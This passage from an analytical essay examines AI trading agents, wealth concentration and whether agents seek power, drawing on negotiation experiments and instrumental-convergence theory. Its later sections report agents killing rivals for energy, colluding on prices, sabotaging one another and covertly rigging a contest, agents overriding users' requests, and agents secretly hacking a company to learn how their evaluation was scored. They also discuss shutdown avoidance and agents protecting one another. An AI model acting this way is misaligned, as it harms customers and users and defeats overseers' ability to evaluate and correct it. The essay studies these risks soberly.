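Some individual gaps were much larger. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

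Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. This $5.55 gap exaggerates the advantage of having Opus, because only the buyer's model differs, and that changes the price of the same item by about $2.45. The rest of the gap probably arose because the agents were trading different items.

Even the estimates for the same item may reflect more than bargaining. The agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic notes that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. More than 500 items were on offer, so finding the right buyer or seller was a large part of the agents' task.

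### What the participants noticed

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After seeing what they would have bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. But this is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with only 28 participants, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

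How long an advantage lasts depends partly on whether owners notice that their agents are losing money, since otherwise they have no reason to switch. Those who notice can switch to a better agent, which is a form of copying.

### Agents that know too little about their owners

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase suited his taste, but the agent had no information that he already had one. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, suggests that this kind of missing information can limit a market more than poor trading does.

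Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and made deals on an open trading floor. To measure how well the agents matched their owners' tastes, Anthropic had each person rank ten books and compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books.

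Ten books make 45 pairs, and the typical agent got about 27 of them right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is about five more than an agent would get by guessing. A sensor that is right 61% of the time about a fair coin gives only 0.024 nats of information, compared with 0.368 for the 90% sensor in the earlier betting examples.

Searching more widely is a poor substitute for knowing the owner better. Suppose that the owner's liking for books and the agent's estimates of it both follow normal distributions, and that the agent can take the book it ranks highest. The table shows how much more the owner likes the chosen book than the average book, in standard deviations.

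| Who chooses | From 10 books | From 1,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is right on 61% of pairs | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| Agent that is right on 75% of pairs | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| The person | 1.54 | 3.24 |

An agent that has 61% agreement with its owner does worse searching a thousand books than the owner does choosing from ten. Raising its agreement to 75% helps as much as letting it search a hundred times as many books. An agent that trades shares doesn't have this problem, because its owner wants more money. Information about the market is therefore worth more to an investor's agent than to a shopper's.

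Anthropic found that the agents traded well once they were on the trading floor, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Haggling over a single price

In other experiments, the agents don't have to search for partners or products. *The Automated but Risky Game* describes negotiations in which one agent sells a product to another. Both know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost. The researchers collected 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and property, and used 50 of them in the main experiment. Each of nine language models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer had one of five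 budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall and GPT-3.5 the worst, though both models are now old. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, they varied by 14.9 points depending on which model was selling.

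A seller's total profit depended on how many deals it closed as well as on its profit rate. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate with number of deals and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

To measure what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more. Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14.1% less as a seller. These percentages mostly reflect expensive property, because the average payment was about $1.4 million.

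These figures describe the price paid, so the effect on profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and a strong agent sells it for $100, the profit is $20. A weak agent that sells it for 9.5% less, or $90.50, cuts the profit by almost half, to $10.50.

### Mistakes that cost the owner money

Some agents broke their instructions as well as bargaining badly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. The stronger models mostly did better, although o3 and o4-mini still exceeded their budgets in nearly 3% of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900.

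Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. In many of these cases, the seller asked about the budget early and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then demanded a price close to the budget. Weak agents also wasted time, and some kept asking for a discount until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its lowest price.

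Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget that produced the largest discounts and the one that produced the smallest. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer that can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, the finding suggests a rich owner's agent may bargain less hard, which would slightly reduce the advantage of being rich. The owner could prevent this by giving the agent a lower spending limit.

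### Better models or better instructions

Project Deal and Project Swap suggest that an agent's model matters more than its instructions. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but their opening prices were about $26 higher, and after accounting for that difference, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

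In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra found almost the opposite. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so a deal at any price in between would split $4,000 of gains. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could run unlimited simulations to test them, and received a bonus based on their agents' gains.

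Many negotiations ended in an even split or with one side gaining nothing, but others fell in between. Participants' characteristics, such as personality, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. A numerical representation of the text they wrote explained 63%, and better models made little difference.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". It found that outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated directly, so delegating to the same technology did not make everyone equally good at bargaining.

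Participants had more control over their agents' instructions in the car experiment than in Project Deal. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed every participant, which probably evened out the quality of the instructions. The only feature of the instructions that the analysis tested was whether people had asked for aggressive bargaining. In the car experiment, participants wrote a whole strategy and could revise it after seeing the results, so their instructions could differ more and have a larger effect.

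An advantage in writing instructions may be hard to keep, because instructions are text that other users can copy almost for free unless the author keeps them secret. A better model, by contrast, costs money every time an agent uses it.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer that knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that did not. The strongest models never accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the weakest did so in 19.2% of negotiations.

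Stronger models created more value, but they did not always get a larger share of it. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one had a small advantage. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But when top models from different companies met, Alibaba's Qwen got only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini got 48%. Project Deal could not have revealed differences between companies' models because both of its models came from Anthropic.

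Instructions about delay did matter a great deal. Liang and Xu told the agents how much value each side would lose if a deal took another round, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. An owner can tell an agent to act more patient than the owner really is, although the best level of patience depended on the agent's role and model. Both sides knew these numbers in the experiment, but a real seller would have to decide whether to believe a buyer that claims to be in no hurry.

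### Separating information from bargaining skill

When a stronger model gets a better price, it may have found better opportunities, learned more about the other side or negotiated better. Project Deal can't separate these explanations because changing the model changes all three abilities at once. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, agents received the same facts whichever model they ran on and had nothing to search for, so the gaps between models come mainly from how well they bargained and followed instructions.

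Even there, the two abilities overlap. A buyer that reveals its budget gives the seller an information advantage, so bargaining skill includes keeping one's own information private and getting the other side to reveal theirs.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) kept the models the same and changed only what the agents knew. They tested ten models, each negotiating with copies of itself. In one setting, two agents swapped two kinds of resources that they valued differently. In another, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, and the rules paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The table compares agents that knew only how the others' values ranked with agents that knew the exact values.

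| Setting | Model | Gains with rankings | Gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swapping | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swapping | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The percentages are shares of the largest possible total gain. Exact information helped some models find better swaps. Others already did nearly as well as possible with the rankings, and they gained less when they had exact information.

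In the auction, knowing each other's numbers can keep a buyer and seller from trading. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. If each knows only its own number, the buyer might offer $75 and the seller might ask $45, so they trade at the midpoint of $60. If each knows both numbers, the buyer may offer only $50 because the seller could accept it, and the seller may ask $70 because the buyer could afford it. They then fail to trade and miss out on a combined gain of $40.

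Erdogan and colleagues distinguish between using information to find valuable trades and using it to claim a larger share of the gains. One pair of Claude Sonnet 5 agents exchanged two units for two when they knew the rankings, which achieved the maximum total gain. When they knew the exact values, the first agent obtained two units for one. It earned more, but the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

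In a separate bargaining game, the researchers scored an equal split as 1, a 75 to 25 split as 0.75 and a failure to agree as 0. Exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but reduced Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Depending on the model, more information can make agreements fairer, make them less fair or prevent them.

In all these comparisons, both sides learned more at the same time, so the results show how information affects the market as a whole but not how much one agent gains by knowing more than another. The negotiations in Liang and Xu come closer to measuring that advantage because only the buyer knew the demand. The buyer got 70% of the gains on average when both agents were Qwen models but only 40% when both were OpenAI models. Buyers and sellers also differed in other ways, but private information did not guarantee a larger share.

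### Letting agents decide how much to search

In experiments on trading with private information, researchers usually give traders the information. Agents in Qian's betting market received their signals for free, as did those in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which covers 3,500 prediction markets. An agent that gathers its own information must also decide when to stop looking.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tests how shopping agents decide when to stop searching in online stores that steer them towards particular products. The researchers reviewed 200 randomly chosen shopping trips. Agents that failed had often compared only a few visible options before buying a product that met the basic requirements, while successful agents searched more broadly. Both groups often stated that they had searched enough, so an agent's confidence was a poor guide to whether it should stop.

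Broader search may not have caused all of the difference, because the agents chose how far to search and some tasks may have been easier than others. The result does show how an agent can waste a large search budget. An agent that could check a thousand products gains nothing from that ability if it stops after five, and the store influences which five it sees.

A better test would vary the model and the breadth of search separately, giving each agent either a weak or a strong model and showing it either ten listings or a thousand. If the strong model earned an extra $3 per deal with both ten and a thousand listings, its advantage would come mainly from bargaining or from judging the listings it saw. If it earned the extra $3 only with a thousand listings, its advantage would come from making better use of a wide search. *Magentic Marketplace* provides a simulated market, covering everything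 from search to payment, where researchers could run this test.

### From a better deal to greater wealth

Better deals lead to concentration only if the agent reinvests its gains. An agent that starts with $1,000, gains 1% on each trade and reinvests everything has $2,705 after 100 trades, 2.7 times as much as a rival with no advantage. If it instead pays its owner the $10 gain after each trade, its account and the payments total only $2,000.

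Savings from shopping also go to the owner instead of into the agent's next trade. If a household spends $20,000 a year through an agent that saves it 2%, it gains $400 a year. If it invested that $400 every year at 5%, it would have about $26,600 after 30 years. But the savings work like a small increase in wages, because they don't raise the return on the wealth the household already has. The same $400 also matters more to a poorer household, since it is 4% of $10,000 in wealth but only 0.04% of $1 million.

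Merchants, by contrast, can spend their profits on more stock. The item in the earlier example costs $80 and sells for $100 with a strong agent or $90.50 with a weak one. If both merchants reinvest everything, then after selling their stock ten times, the one with the strong agent has multiplied its money by 9.3 and the one with the weak agent by 3.4, which makes the first 2.7 times as rich as the second. However, the first merchant would have to sell about seven and a half times as many items in the tenth batch as in the first, without lowering its prices.

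The weaker merchant could also switch to the better model. Anthropic estimates that a seller gains $2.68 from having Opus and a buyer gains $2.45. If these effects add up, the price is only 23 cents higher when both sides have Opus than when both have Haiku. As with faster connections in high-frequency trading, the price advantage largely disappears once everyone has upgraded, but people still pay for the upgrade. Wealth would become more concentrated if some owners could not afford the better model or did not notice that they needed it.

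Poorer owners may still benefit from a weak agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy have now, such as brokers and personal assistants. Project Deal compared Haiku with Opus rather than with people trading for themselves, so it doesn't show whether Haiku's users would have been better off without an agent.

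None of these one-off markets measured how wealth accumulates. Project Deal lasted a week, and its participants kept their purchases and received the rest of their budget as a gift card. In the negotiation experiments, a good deal did not give an agent more money for the next one. Qian's agents carried their winnings from round to round, but they did not haggle or search. A market that ran for months and let agents spend their earnings on wider search or a stronger model could show whether early gains lead to a lasting advantage.

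## From wealth to influence, and whether agents seek power

Wealth gives its holder influence when other people's prices, choices or prospects depend on that holder. An AI agent normally owns nothing, so the influence usually goes to its principal, the developer of its model, or a company whose systems they both need.

### How market share becomes influence

A big enough buyer or seller moves prices just by trading, as Kyle's insider did. A seller can also charge customers different prices for the same thing. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers ordered the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop, a dozen eggs cost some of them $3.99 and others $4.79, a 20% difference. Only the seller could see the full range of prices. Instacart described its price tests as limited and random, and ended them within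 two weeks of the report.

Power over prices normally lies with the principal, who owns the pricing agent and keeps the profit. It shifts towards the software's developer when competing sellers all use the same program. The US Justice Department took this view of RealPage, which supplied landlords with rent-setting software, and treated the company as a party to the landlords' coordination.

Influence also comes from choosing which sellers a shopper sees. A person who searches Amazon can scroll past the sponsored listings, but an agent returns a short list, and the shopper never sees what it left out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser that can shop there for its users. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked Comet, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, but the case continues. The shopper has little say over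 the list whether the store or the agent's provider ends up controlling it, even though the agent is supposed to act for the shopper.

A model's developer can have this kind of power without owning any of the money. If a million agents run on one model and each spends $1,000 a year, a change to the model that moves 2% of their spending from one brand to another redirects $20 million a year.

When an agent is hard to replace, most of the benefit goes to developers and the companies that control cloud computing, software platforms and payments. Sharp and colleagues point out that customers who use a model on its developer's servers avoid the cost of running it but have little control over updates. If switching to a rival would cost a business $5,000 in staff time, its supplier can charge up to $5,000 more than the rival before the business would save money by switching. People with few alternatives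 are likely to depend on their agents most, so a failure or a price rise would hurt them most.

Data on others gives power to whoever sees both sides of a deal. Manchon cites an Oxford study of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, drivers' hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19 after inflation, while Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and the timing alone doesn't prove that better data caused the change. But Uber knows both what each passenger pays and what each driver earns, while passengers and drivers see only their own side. Here the principal that runs the platform holds the power. A model's developer could be in the same position if buyers' and sellers' agents both ran on its servers and it was free to use the data they sent.

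Knowing more does not necessarily give an agent influence over other agents. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options and voted. Every agent had the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were split among them. Groups that ran on Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups that ran on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in these groups either kept their decisive facts to themselves or failed to persuade the others.

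Political spending has a fixed cost, like the $10,000 search. Suppose a $1 million campaign raises the chance of stopping a new rule by 10 percentage points, and the rule would cost an industry $100 million. A company with 60% of the market would expect to save $6 million from the campaign. One with 5% would expect to save only $500,000, so it would not pay for the campaign alone. The sums can be much larger. Fortune, which published Manchon's article, describes Google co-founder Sergey Brin's campaign against a single ballot measure as a $102 million fight.

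Agents could increase the political influence that money buys. Sharp and colleagues warn that rich organisations could use large numbers of agents to run influence campaigns or flood public consultations with comments. The principal has the power in this case, because it chooses the cause and pays for the agents. Agents could also help campaigners who can't afford staff.

### Agentic inequality

Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Their framework has three parts:

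- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all. The agent must be on sale and legal where they live, and they must be able to afford it, understand it and use it in their language.
- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most, because an agent without access to outside systems can only give advice.
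- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run. Several cheap agents can sometimes replace one good one, particularly if they differ from one another.

Anthropic's experiments give an example of what an owner can gain from quantity. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison favors the team, because about half of the flaws it found were in places where the independent agents were not told to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so an owner who could afford both methods would find more than with either alone.

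In this account, agents differ from earlier technologies because they can compete directly with other people's agents and because an owner can hand them many tasks at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool.

Agents could also narrow existing gaps. They could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out, compare prices, spot deceptive offers, and let a small company do work that used to require a large staff. In several studies, AI tools helped inexperienced workers most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this result applies to agents that run a whole process with little human input. Most of their other examples are predictions.

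Cheap agents seem most likely to narrow gaps in tasks where their users don't compete. If a basic agent helps a household claim a $3,000 benefit, the household gets $3,000 even if someone else has a better agent. In a negotiation, the same agent's value depends on who is on the other side. Users with the weaker model in Project Deal did not seem to notice that they were losing money.

### Two paths to concentration

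In the betting pool, nearly all the money went to the agent with the better sensor, although it only bet in proportion to its beliefs. Market selection can concentrate wealth this way even if no agent wants power.

The other path requires agents that pursue resources and information because these help with almost any goal. Both paths could lead to the same distribution of wealth, but the agents would behave differently when their owners intervened. If owners withdraw the agents' profits after every round, selection weakens, and an agent that only places bets does nothing to stop the withdrawals. An agent that pursued resources would have a reason to hide the profits or prevent the withdrawals.

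### Why almost any goal might favour power

The second path rests on an idea called instrumental convergence, which is older than today's agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits its most prominent versions to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. They argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, and gaining resources, information and better reasoning. For example, an agent can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off.

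Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. (The final version appeared in 2021.) Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state gives it a fixed reward. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, much as an investor discounts future spending. Its power in a state s is

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

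Here V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R is the reward for already being in s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the first factor converts the total into an amount per step.

Suppose rewards are random numbers between zero and one, and the agent can go to any of n states and stay there. Its power is n/(n + 1), which is 0.50 for one state, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. As in Stigler's search for the lowest price, each extra option adds less than the one before.

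The theorem concerns what agents choose. Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes. A very patient agent goes wherever the reward is highest. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

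Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. If one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the proof, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any rearrangement that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger.

The result requires an agent that behaves optimally in a finite world with the right symmetries. The shutdown result also requires the agent to maximise its average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also give an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

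The theorem implies little about information gathering because its agent has nothing to learn. The agent already sees which state it is in and behaves as if it knew the consequences of every action.

### Does the theorem apply to trained models?

Real agents learn their behaviour in training, and their developers choose rewards for a purpose instead of at random. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another extension, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in 2023. They argue that when several goals are compatible with an agent's training, an agent that learns one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

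Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing that power is useful for a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that even an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to harm anyone seriously.

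Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of nine harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland then contains 9 of the 12 final states, so by the same reasoning as before, 75% of reward assignments favour going there. If this predicts what real agents would do, developers can easily make them harmless. If a clever agent would instead treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, we can't infer much about its choices from the number of states.

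Rearranging rewards may also be a poor guide to what training produces. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady cross the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values the person puts on these four outcomes would rank a crime highest, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a capable model with reasonably good training is in a similar position. This is a strong objection to predictions based on the theorem alone, but it doesn't show how good any particular agent's training is.

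His evidence on that point is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an old model, whether it would give every human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A model's answer to a question like this is a poor guide to what it does when it hits an obstacle during hours of unsupervised work.

Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give them a wider range of probabilities. If one choice lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first.

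But most real choices give an agent some abilities and take away others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, no measure of power can always predict which option an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each.

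| Agent | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any of three outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Happy with only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Each agent wants a different kind of power, so an observer who doesn't know the agents' goals can't say which choice gives an agent more power.

Tarsney's model does cover information. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it never takes away an option and often adds better ones. This supports the idea that agents with almost any goal would welcome it. But searching costs money in most markets, and rivals may react to what an agent knows, as in the auctions where buyers and sellers gained less once they knew each other's exact values.

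According to Tarsney, the argument is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Most of the markets described so far are closer to the second case. Selection could still lead to power-seeking, because if it gave one agent control of most of a market, seeking the rest would be less risky and more rewarding.

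### Language models in a world of scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a world like Sugarscape. Agents on a 30 by 30 grid spent two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and they died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

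In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents each had 20 units and no way to find more. The table shows how often an agent attacked under the standard instructions and under the same instructions plus one sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Standard instructions | Told it is a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
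| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Some agents apologised before attacking. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of genuine survival instincts, which is too strong. The percentages and reported spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials with the standard instructions and in one of six with the extra sentence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The instructions also listed killing as a way to get energy. Because the agents had no task to complete, the experiment cannot test whether an agent takes more than its task requires.

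In another experiment, the agents did have a task, which was to fetch treasure. In one version, the path led through poison that would kill them "soon". Three models that had always obeyed when the path was safe obeyed only a third of the time when it was poisoned. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both versions, so the larger models generally put the task ahead of survival. Some of the agents that refused may have expected to die before they reached the treasure, in which case turning back would not show that they valued survival over the task.

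In the study, agents that foraged alone travelled long distances more often than random movement would produce, but they may simply have been looking for energy. In a world with plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This is weak evidence of a drive to gather information, because only one of the two models kept exploring and doing so took little energy. Moving uses only one more unit per step than staying still, and a single energy source provides 50.

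### Collusion and sabotage among agents with ordinary tasks

Anthropic's experiments used more recent models and gave them tasks. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profits. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

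Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement by matching each other's prices. Suppose three sellers each charge 15, spend 10 per customer and serve 100 customers, so each earns 500. A seller that cuts its price to 14 and wins all 300 customers earns 1,200. But if the others match the cut before any customers move, it still has only 100 customers and earns 400. The faster rivals can see and match a price, the less anyone gains by cutting it. Information about rivals therefore helped these agents avoid competing, and all of them profited at their customers' expense.

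The most serious conflict arose over a shared computer, where three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program in a different language without at first knowing about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised harmful code as a rival's work.

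Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. In most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first locked out its rivals and then let them back in. The most capable models weren't always the most cooperative, and they could take over faster than less capable ones.

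Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to be obvious about it. The other two accepted defeat, so their users did not get what they had asked for. The Rust agent gained influence by shaping the rules of the contest, without having more wealth than its rivals.

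Agents can also work against other people's interests in everyday settings. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four settings in which users' agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests.

The clearest case outside a planned experiment on conflict is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation they were taking was scored.

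### Is gathering information a form of power-seeking?

The break-in is the best evidence here that agents will go to great lengths for information. It fits the idea that information is useful for other goals, since an agent that knows how its evaluators award points can get more of them. But the agents seem to have wanted one kind of information for one purpose. None of the experiments found agents collecting information in general to become rich or powerful.

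Motives are hard to infer from behaviour. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study in which agents protected one another, behaviour the researchers named "peer-preservation". Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, said that the name described an outcome and did not imply that the models were motivated to protect each other. Critics suggested that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation.

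Power-seeking means acting to gain resources, options or control beyond what the assigned task needs, so the same action can count as power-seeking for one task and not for another. A trading agent that earns as much as it can is doing its job, even if it ends up with most of the market. So is a shopping agent that checks 140 sellers for a laptop. If the shopping agent breaks into a seller's files to learn the lowest price the seller would accept, it breaks the law but is still pursuing its task. If it keeps that access after buying the laptop, it has gained something the task didn't need.

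By this standard, the agents that matched prices were not seeking power, since they were instructed to make a profit, but they still harmed their customers. The sabotage on the shared computer is harder to classify. Three agents with different goals all tried to take control of the same machine, as instrumental convergence predicts. But each had a task it could not finish while the others interfered, and many gave up control once they understood the conflict.

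Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same test with only one agent on the computer. If the agent still locked out every other account, rivalry could not be the reason. They could also test whether agents seek information they don't need for their tasks, by giving agents many different tasks and offering them data for sale that could not improve their results. A single purchase might be a mistake. If agents bought the data regardless of their task, and bought more when they expected to keep it for later, that would be much better evidence that they seek information for power.

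## Rules that could limit concentration

A rule limits concentration only if it acts on a step that causes concentration. An auction can cancel a speed advantage but doesn't reduce the advantage of better forecasting. A wealth tax slows the growth of large fortunes whether information or luck produced them. Each rule also has a drawback, usually less trade, less research or slower growth.

### Auctions that cancel small speed advantages

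The speed races in London happen because exchanges process orders one at a time, so a few millionths of a second can decide who trades. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, consider this a flaw in market design. They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at once at a single price.

Suppose news arrives at a random moment and one program is five millionths of a second faster than another. The faster program's lead matters only if the news arrives in the last five millionths of a second before an auction, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening. Otherwise both orders arrive in time, and the program that offers the better price trades.

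The interval between auctions has to be long compared with the difference in the agents' processing times. If one language-model agent needs 5 seconds to read a company report and another needs 20, an auction every tenth of a second still leaves the first agent about 15 seconds ahead.

The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with Korean stocks before and after the switch. Dealers lost more to traders who reacted to news first, as Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. Their other costs and profits fell by less than these losses rose, so trading became more expensive overall. In rarely traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out.

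Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) examines the same switch and favours continuous trading. According to The TRADE, the firm found that continuous trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, and Indriawan and colleagues' comparison with Korea only partly corrects for the pandemic's effects.

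Both studies found that trading volume rose. Exchanges earn fees on volume, so they have little reason to adopt auctions even if investors would pay less to trade.

### Delays on exchanges

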